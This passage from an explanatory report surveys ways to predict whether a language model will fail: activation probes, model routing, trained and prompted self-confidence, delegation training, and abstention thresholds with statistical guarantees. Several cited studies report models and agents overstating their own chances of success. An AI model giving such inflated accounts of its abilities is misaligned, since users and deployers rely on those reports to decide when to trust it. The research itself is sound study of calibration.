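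A model's activations can predict how hard people find a problem better than they predict whether the model will solve it. The length of the model's reasoning has a similar limitation. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so warning users whenever the model was likely to reason at length would raise many false alarms.

### Choosing a model with probes

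Lugoloobi and colleagues also used probes to send each problem to one of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models or GPT-OSS-20B at one of its three reasoning settings. Each option has a predicted chance of success $p$ and an average cost $c$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The router picks the option with the highest $p-\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda=0.1$, a cheap option with $p=0.85$ and $c=0.1$ scores 0.84, so the router picks it over an expensive option with $p=0.93$ and $c=1$, which scores 0.83.

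On MATH, this routing matched the high setting's 92% accuracy while cutting the cost by about 70%, from $40 to about $12.60. But using the medium setting for every problem cost about $11.80 and was 91.4% accurate, so the probes added less than one percentage point of accuracy at a slightly higher cost. A perfect router would have reached 95.7% for about $6.40, so better probes could improve accuracy and lower the cost.

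The savings also depend on the queries. On the 2025 AIME, the router matched the best option at 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, one of the 7-billion-parameter models was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting, so a deployer could have used that model for every query, without probes.

### Predicting whether code will work

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested a probe on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, passed the unit tests for 40% of the tasks on its first attempt. Di Cicco saved the last token's vector at eight of the upper layers and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the model's code would pass, choosing the layer using only the training tasks. The average AUROC over 50 random splits of the tasks was 0.881.

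Longer programming prompts may describe harder tasks, so a probe could do well just by detecting prompt length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models fitted to length did no better. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, predicting that number from the prompt's token count. The probe then received only the differences between the actual and predicted numbers. For example, if the line predicts 3.5 for a 300-token prompt and the actual number is 4.1, the probe gets 0.6. After this correction, the probe's AUROC was still 0.842.

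The correction rules out a simple effect of length, but the probe could still be detecting a task's topic or the kind of algorithm it requires. This is a serious possibility on LiveCodeBench, where Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether any of five attempts would pass. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, predictions based on word content alone reached an AUROC of 0.86, close to the probe's 0.91. For the DeepSeek model, they were slightly better than the probe's, at 0.83 against 0.81.

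Di Cicco's model could also write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some failures may be programs that were cut off, which could be easier to predict than mistakes in the code. An AUROC of 0.88 is useful for flagging risky tasks in this setting, but we would need to compare it with predictions based on word content alone to know how much of it depends on the activations.

### When models reason for longer

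Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the linear probe's average AUROC on math questions fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. However, the accuracy is for MATH alone, and the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The results for each of these benchmarks, and for the AMC, look quite different.

| Test set | Test questions | Accuracy, low to high reasoning | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
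|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The probe did not get worse on MATH. About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from the AIME, where the model got 28 of 30 questions right at the high reasoning setting. The probe's AUROC of 0.375 on the AIME therefore depends on how it ranked only two failures.

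The same two failures explain why the small neural network seemed to recover the information at high reasoning. Its average AUROC there was 0.76, which suggested that the activations still held the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. But it beat the linear probe only on the AIME, and did worse on MATH and GSM8K. When predicting success rates on the AMC at high reasoning, its rank correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

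The AMC gives better evidence of a real decline, because it has nearly 3,000 test questions and the AUROC fell by about 0.10. Similarly, a probe on MATH had an AUROC of 0.84 for the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for the DeepSeek version that reasons at length. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make failures harder to predict on some tasks, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

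Part of the decline on the AMC has nothing to do with activations, since the AUROC for word content also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63. Longer reasoning probably fixes many of the failures that were easiest to predict, such as those on problems that need many steps. The remaining failures would then have less in common.

Another likely reason is that a model that reasons at length can recover from its mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on a set of 500 MATH problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of attempts that contained at least one detected error, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. It is hard to tell from a model's state before it starts whether it will notice a mistake halfway through its work. Other behaviour may be settled earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes could detect, before a reasoning model's visible thinking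 began, whether it was going to call a tool.

Success is still fairly predictable even when a model reasons at length. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, predicted the outcome of one attempt from the same model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873 on 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although usually only one other attempt was available. It was 0.981 for a smaller reasoning model with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe applied four tokens into the smaller model's reasoning reached 0.849. The probe had little training data because there were so few problems, but the gap suggests that predictors could still improve considerably before the model's own inconsistency limits them.

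Waiting until the model has started to reason might improve predictions while still warning the user before they see an answer, but the results are mixed. The AUROC of Bulut's probe fell as the reasoning went on, to about 0.55 after 32 tokens. The probe was also no better than guessing at telling right from wrong attempts at the same problem, so it had mostly been detecting which problems were hard. Detecting difficulty is useful for an advance warning, but the best time to do it is right after the model reads the query.

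Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had more success with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic questions. A probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.758. When the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 such pairs. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the prediction may not require activations. Activations from the middle of the reasoning can also mislead, because they may reflect a wrong idea that the model later drops rather than the correctness of its final answer (*HSRM*, 2026).

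Today's leading models usually reason at length, so the results at high reasoning are more relevant to them than those at low reasoning. But the model tested is much smaller than the leading ones, and the AMC and MATH results differ so much that a developer would have to measure the effect on its own queries. As with assessors, strong models also provide few failures to train a probe on. A model that is right 99% of the time fails on about 100 of 10,000 graded queries. A product that lets users choose how long the model thinks may also need a separate probe for each setting, which is what Lugoloobi and colleagues used.

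### Who can use activations

Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) note in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* that developers already use probes as a first stage of monitoring, before checks that take more compute. Using a probe requires access to the activations, which in practice means having the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. A deployer can download the weights of open models such as GPT-OSS-20B, but not those of a closed model reached through an API. Internal Confidence also requires the weights because it uses vectors from inside the model.

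The developer of a closed model could run a probe itself and return the score with or before each answer. Deployers would then have to rely on the developer's grading and definition of failure. Outside researchers could still check whether the scores match the results, but could not build a competing probe.

A deployer could also use an open model's activations to predict a closed model's failures. Ashuach and colleagues found that this mostly works, but less well on facts that only one of the two models knows. When Ji and colleagues used Mistral-7B's activations to predict hallucinations in Llama2-7B, prediction accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering and from 89.0% to 85.4% on summarization.

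## Asking the model whether it will succeed

Anyone who can query a model, even only through an API, can also ask it how likely it is to answer correctly. This doesn't require the model's activations or a set of graded answers. The probability the model gives, in words or numbers, is called its stated confidence. Without special training, models almost always state too high a probability, so some developers train them to estimate it.

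### P(IK), a trained estimate

Anthropic researchers have trained models to make estimates of this kind. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that an answer already proposed is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question, estimated before it proposes an answer.

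The team tried two ways of producing P(IK). One adds an extra output to the model, called a value head, which gives a score at the last token of the question, much as a probe would. The other asks the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", and trains it to reply with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The researchers had hoped the second method would work much better on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but they saw no large benefit, and their main results come from the value head.

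The training uses only right and wrong answers, but it teaches the model a probability. With 100 sampled answers, for example, the station question appears in the training data 100 times, with 60 labels for "knows" and 40 for "doesn't know". If the model predicts $p$ each time, the usual training loss is

$$-60\log p-40\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.6$. The model therefore learns to predict its success rate.

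P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint for a mathematics problem. On new types of tasks, it kept some of its predictive power, but Kadavath and colleagues found that it was less well calibrated.

### Asking without training

Most deployers can't retrain the model they use, so they can only ask it whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well this works in three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models.

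In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks and asked for its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the task yet and warned that failing after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. Every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

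The researchers turned off reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden reasoning before stating a probability. A deployer would face the same problem, since a model that reasons at length before giving its confidence may use about as much compute on the warning as on the answer.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine programming contract offers in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt. Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the models had solved beforehand and half for tasks that all of them had failed. Leaving out borderline tasks should make it easier to choose whether to accept a contract.

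If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is $(a-b)/2$. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing, while one that predicts perfectly earns $0.50 per contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, and its profit rose even though it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Its estimates had been informative from the start, but it had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from them.

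Some overconfidence remained in every model. After failing half of the tasks shown in the prompt, all of them still predicted success more than half the time on average. Their choices were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an existing program. After every tool call, such as running a command, the agent estimated its chance of succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success after finishing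 than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Forecasts before long coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files. For each task, a separate agent running the same model made the forecast. It could read the code and its history but not run or change anything. After the work was done, another such agent reviewed the proposed fix and estimated the chance that it was correct.

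| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 27% | 22% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 64% | 99% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| AUROC of the review afterwards | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The last row is for a forecaster that gives every task the model's true average success rate. It uses no information about individual tasks, but its Brier score is better than all three models'. Rescaling could correct much of the overconfidence, but it wouldn't help much with Gemini 3 Pro, which gave almost every task a forecast near 100%.

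Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. The shared prediction was right on only 13% of those tasks.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked tasks better than ordinary reviews made afterwards. This is surprising, because the reviewers could see the fix as well as the task. But the evidence is weak, because the difference is not statistically significant for any single model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for the reviews. If the two kinds of estimates were equally good, the forecasts would still do better for all three models at least one time in eight.

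Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another program, which it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the fix failed. When the researchers told reviewers to search for bugs, the AUROC for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.55 to 0.64, the same as for its forecasts before the work, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it fell slightly.

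Estimates made during the work were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on tasks it failed. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

### Terminal tasks and newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested how well models forecast their own success on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, such as configuring a server. They gave each model only the task description, averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. On a set of 100 tasks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, all three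 models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

A model's predicted chance of success can be far from its actual success rate. On one task from the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of getting a server with login tokens to work. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

GLM-5.2's forecasts were the best of the three, but they may contain little information about individual tasks. Their Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of attempts there, so a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored 0.20. Lowering every forecast by 13 points would cut the model's score by $0.13^2$, or about 0.02, making it barely better than the constant forecast.

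Tests of this year's later models also show overconfidence, although the published forecasts were made after the models had finished the work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The models had more information than they would have had before starting, and the prompt told them that the hidden cases differed from the ones used during development. Their forecasts before starting would probably not be much better calibrated, but this test can't confirm that.

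*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap in long agent tasks. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. The early estimates were also poor at ranking attempts by their chance of success, and confidence at the last step was better calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues, however, found an advantage for early forecasts, so it is still unclear whether seeing the work generally helps a model judge it.

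### Training a model to recognise its limits

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) began by confirming that asking a model whether it will succeed is not enough to predict its failures. They gave 490 mathematics problems to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and asked each model whether it would solve the problem itself or pass it to a stronger system. Every model said it would solve more problems than it got right.

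They then trained six open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters to make this choice. The method has five steps:

1. The model attempts each training query five times.
2. The researchers label the query "self-solve" or "delegate". For mathematics, one correct answer in five is enough for "self-solve". For multiple-choice science questions, where a guess is more likely to succeed, the model needs at least three.
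3. The model reads the query again and writes a short analysis followed by its decision, without solving the problem. It does this 16 times per query.
4. Each decision earns a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This form of reinforcement learning compares each response with the other 15. Suppose 12 of the 16 decisions match the label, and a match earns a reward of 1 and a mismatch −1. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so a matching response gets a training signal of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87, or about 0.58, and a mismatching one gets about −1.73. If all 16 decisions are the same, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that query.

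That was a serious problem for the Qwen3 models, which initially chose "self-solve" almost every time. The team therefore first trained them on queries where the 16 responses included both decisions. After training with this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose "self-solve" on 426 of the 490 test problems, compared with 484 without it.

The label for mathematics is generous because it requires only one correct answer in five, and this limits what the decision tells a user. If a model has a success rate of 0.2 on a problem, it has a $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of meeting that requirement. The problem will therefore usually be labeled "self-solve", although a single answer will be wrong four times in five. HalluciBot's label has the opposite bias, since one wrong answer marks a query as risky. A deployer who shows users one answer would want a stricter rule than one in five. The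 team tried requiring three correct answers, and the model learned that rule about as well.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

A simpler way to teach the decision is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the correct label for each query. Because the same weights also solve the problems, this training can change the ability the model is learning to assess. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the test queries again and scored its decisions against the new results. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions. On mathematics, a Qwen3-4B model that always chose "self-solve" would score 0.43.

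| Model | Macro F1, untrained | Macro F1, fine-tuned on labels | Macro F1, reinforcement learning | Ability kept, fine-tuned | Ability kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 10.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 13.3% | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 89.2% | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 84.3% | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2.1% | 101.9% |
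| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 3.0% | 100.8% |

These results are for mathematics, and "ability kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before it. Fine-tuning on labels nearly destroyed four of the six models' ability to solve problems. The loss was greater on science questions, where models kept only 20% of their accuracy on average. As Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on science questions, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels while its accuracy collapsed. Those labels described what the model could do before training, so they no longer applied to the fine-tuned model.

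Reinforcement learning preserved the models' average accuracy and also seems to have preserved which problems they could solve. After training, 4.5% of the "self-solve" and "delegate" labels changed across mathematics and coding tests, compared with about 5.4% that would change by chance if an unchanged model repeated the five attempts.

Other kinds of fine-tuning reduced accuracy less. Models trained on a written rationale as well as the label kept between 83% and 91% of their accuracy on average. Those trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own, kept about 99% or more. In a separate comparison on mathematics, however, LoRA scored 0.73 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.62 for the 4-billion one, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. A probe on the same models without fine-tuning scored 0.70 and 0.71.

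Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage on science, where its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. For Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on rationales scored slightly higher, at 0.60 to 0.61, but reduced the model's accuracy by 5% to 7%.

### What the decision costs

The trained Qwen3-4B model generated about 151 tokens per mathematics problem to reach its decision, which took 0.39 seconds. The number of tokens varies with the model and subject, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 540 per science question. This method takes much more computation than a probe, but less than generating and comparing several answers.

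Much of this text may be unnecessary. When the team asked three trained models to state the decision first, so that generation could stop there, macro F1 fell by 0.3 to 4.7 points out of 100. This also suggests the models were not simply starting to solve the problem in their written analysis.

For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, the trained decision scored 0.80. Internal Confidence, the best method that used only the query and needed no training, scored 0.57. Measuring agreement among five generated answers scored 0.78, so the trained decision, made in advance, did as well here as a method that needed five full answers. On science questions, the trained decision scored 0.64 and agreement among five answers scored 0.75. Depending on the subject, a deployer who can generate several answers may therefore get better warnings by waiting for them.

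### How much of it is self-knowledge

The mathematics test mixes easy school problems with very hard competition problems. A model could therefore do well just by recognising where a problem comes from, as could the assessors tested on a mix of benchmarks. To check this, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source. This keeps any tendency to delegate competition problems but breaks the link between a decision and a particular problem.

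The shuffle lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 0.80 to 0.70. Random decisions would score about 0.47, so recognising the source could explain around 70% of the model's original improvement over chance. The other five models lost between 3 and 9 points. The models had learned something about individual problems, but less than the headline scores suggest.

A second test compared the Qwen3 models with OLMoE, a model from another laboratory. The team had each model attempt 722 programming problems 32 times each. Among problems that were equally hard for OLMoE, a Qwen3 model's decisions still correlated with its own success rate, at 0.22 to 0.32. Among problems that were equally hard for the Qwen3 model, its decisions correlated with OLMoE's success rate at only 0.04 to 0.09. The decisions therefore seem to partly reflect the model's own ability, and not only how hard the problems are for language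 models in general.

None of the Qwen3 models had been trained to make these decisions on programming problems, so the same problems also test how well the training transfers. Before training, both models tried to solve almost every problem. After training on mathematics or science, they chose to attempt at least 95% of the easy problems from one contest-based set but only 11% to 33% of the hard ones. Macro F1 rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

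Warnings based on those scores are usually right but miss most failures. The science-trained Qwen3-4B delegated 81 of the 722 programming problems, and it would have solved only 18% of those. But it failed about 234 problems overall, so it delegated around 28% of the ones it couldn't solve. A user who saw no warning would still face a 26% chance of failure.

Training on science transferred to mathematics better than the reverse. Models trained on science scored 0.78 to 0.79 on mathematics, almost as high as those trained on mathematics. When trained on mathematics and tested on science, the smaller model scored 0.63 and the larger one only 0.51. On Omni-MATH, a separate set of mathematics problems rated by difficulty, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest.

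### Training agents on how their tasks turn out

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and it is often unclear whether any one step was right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore uses the final result to train every confidence estimate along the way. At each step, the agent chooses an action and states its chance of eventually completing the task. If it states $c$ and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success or 0 for failure, the confidence part of its reward is

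$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

This is one minus the squared error in the Brier score, so the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success.

Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on recorded attempts at simulated household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. AUROC rose in all three environments, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output often did better.

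| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length alone | After training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The step number helps predict failure because failed attempts tend to go on longer. If every successful attempt took 10 steps and every failed one ran to a limit of 50, an agent with no insight into its chances could score well by stating slightly less confidence at each step, whatever happened. Four-fifths of the steps in failed attempts would come after step 10 and so get lower confidence than any step in a successful attempt. On the remaining fifth, the agent would do no better than guessing. Its AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, although it could not distinguish a success from a failure at any given step.

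The effect can make an agent look self-aware when it is only counting steps. Evaluators can avoid most of the effect by comparing estimates from the same step, as Barkan and colleagues did. The first step is the most relevant for advance warnings because the agent has chosen an action but has not yet seen its result.

Hathidara made that comparison after training the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld. AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the version of the reward. The agent still solved about 20% of its tasks, so the training had not reduced its ability. At the first step, it could not tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. But it had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and that is mainly what a deployer needs to know to warn users before the work begins.

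Calibration improved much more than ranking. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of this improvement probably came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

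## Choosing between answering, warning, declining and handing over

Once a failure predictor has scored a query, the deployer can let the model answer as usual, have it answer with a warning, have it decline, or pass the query to a stronger model or a person. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to fail and how bad each outcome would be.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_{\text{error}}$, declining costs $C_{\text{decline}}$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If a query's risk of failure is $r$, answering costs $r\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average, while declining always costs $C_{\text{decline}}$. Answering is therefore cheaper when

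$$r<\frac{C_{\text{decline}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and declining does 30, the model should answer only when the risk of error is below 30%. It gets the station question wrong 40% of the time, so answering would do 40 units of harm on average and it should decline. For a casual user, getting the year wrong does only 60 units of harm, so the threshold rises to 50% and the model should answer.

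The rule assumes that the predicted risks are correct. If a predictor wrongly puts the station question's risk at 10%, the model will answer, and the average cost will still be 40. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the predictor underestimates risk only on history questions, a deployer could similarly set a stricter threshold for history than for mathematics.

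### Coverage and selective risk

Declining some queries and answering the rest is called selective prediction. It trades coverage, the share of queries answered, against selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

In this invented example, a deployer sorts 1,000 graded queries by predicted risk and splits them into five groups of 200. The model fails 260 of the 1,000 queries. Each row of the table below adds the next-safest group to the queries the model answers.

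| Queries answered | Failures in the added group | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 400 | 16 | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 600 | 40 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 800 | 80 | 80% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 26% | 26% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here it starts at 2% and climbs more steeply as the model answers harder queries. Random scores would give a flat line at 26%, because declining queries at random doesn't change the error rate among those the model answers. A perfect ordering would keep the curve at zero up to 74% coverage, but no advance predictor can achieve that if the model gets some queries right only part of the time.

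The groups have failure rates of 2%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 60%. With Chow's threshold of 30%, the model answers the first three groups, which gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. The threshold is the highest risk the deployer accepts on any one query, while the selective risk is the average over all the queries answered. If a deployer who wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong confuses the two and has the model decline every query with a risk above 10%, the model answers only 400 queries, 200 fewer than it could while still meeting that target.

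Many deployers can't say how bad an error is compared with a declined query. They could instead fix a target selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix a target coverage and minimise risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a single threshold on risk. Choosing a target therefore implies a judgement about how bad a declined query is relative to an error. In the example, a 10% target puts the threshold between 20% and 40%, so the deployer is treating a declined query as between a fifth and two-fifths as bad as an error.

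Some targets require declining many queries however good the predictor is. If the model's overall error rate is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, the best possible predictor declines only queries that would have failed. Declining a share $d$ of all queries then leaves an error rate of $(\mu-d)/(1-d)$, which meets the target only if

$$d\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this minimum before trying any method for setting thresholds. In the example, it is 0.16/0.90, or 18%. The invented predictor declines 40% to reach the same target, and the extra 22 percentage points come from its imperfect ordering of the queries. The minimum can be much higher with real models. In Kotte's results for NQ Open, a set of short factual questions, five models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% target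 would mean declining at least 78% of the questions.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The error rates in the table describe 1,000 past queries, and the rates on future queries could be higher by chance. A method from July 2026 allows for this by using confidence intervals. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe these steps:

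1. The deployer collects a calibration set of graded queries and gives each one a risk score.
2. The deployer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the grades.
3. For each threshold, the deployer counts the queries the model would answer, $n$, and the wrong answers among them, $k$.
4. The deployer computes an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
5. The deployer picks the threshold that answers the most queries while keeping the bound at or below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

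The simpler of their two bounds is

$$B=\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the bound. With several candidates, the deployer divides the total accepted chance among them. The other option is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter when errors are rare.

Suppose the deployer in the example wants at most 10% wrong answers and accepts a 5% chance of missing that target. Splitting the 5% equally across five candidate thresholds gives each a $\gamma$ of 1%. At 40% coverage, the model gives 20 wrong answers out of 400, so the simple bound is 5% + 7.6% = 12.6%, which is too high. It is also too high at every other threshold, so no threshold meets the target under the simple bound. The exact bound at 40% coverage is about 8%, which meets the target. At 60% coverage,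 the observed error rate is already 10%, so any upper bound exceeds the target. Requiring the guarantee therefore reduces coverage from 60% to 40%.

In Dong and Shinnou's experiments, a stricter error target also left more questions unanswered. Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of a set of trivia questions wrong when it answered them all. With the exact bound, it could answer 83% of them under a 10% error target, but only 39% under a 5% target. At 5%, the simple bound gave no usable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data. Their scores came from ten sampled answers per question, but the method works with any score, including one computed before the model answers.

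The guarantee also counts "unattainable" as a success, which matters when a target is barely achievable. On a set of commonsense questions, the exact bound gave a threshold for Vicuna-13B with a 5% error target in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, slightly above the target, probably because some thresholds had passed by luck. A deployer who keeps trying new splits or predictors until one passes would worsen this problem.

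Some guarantees instead limit the share of all queries that receive a wrong answer. At 60% coverage, the model in the example answers 600 of 1,000 queries and gets 60 wrong, which is 6% of the queries but 10% of the answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits the share of queries answered wrongly, and only on average over possible calibration sets. It points out that a particular test can therefore show an error rate above the target without contradicting the guarantee.

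All of these guarantees assume that new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set and that the model stays the same. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, from November 2026, still makes a similar assumption. If a tenth of new queries come from an unfamiliar source, the bound in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* allows the share of all queries that the model answers wrongly to rise by up to 10 percentage points.

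Larger changes can make the guarantee worthless. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 16 cases, the model's overall error rate on the second dataset was above the target, and in 14 of those the answers it gave also missed the target. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, had more success with models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a support ticket. Using a learned risk score, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data, compared with 5 to 15 using only the probability of the top option. Their procedure accepts a 10% chance of failure even when nothing changes, or about 3 tests in 27, so the learned score held up fairly well. But they state that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change that the calibration data didn't include.

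### Adding a warning

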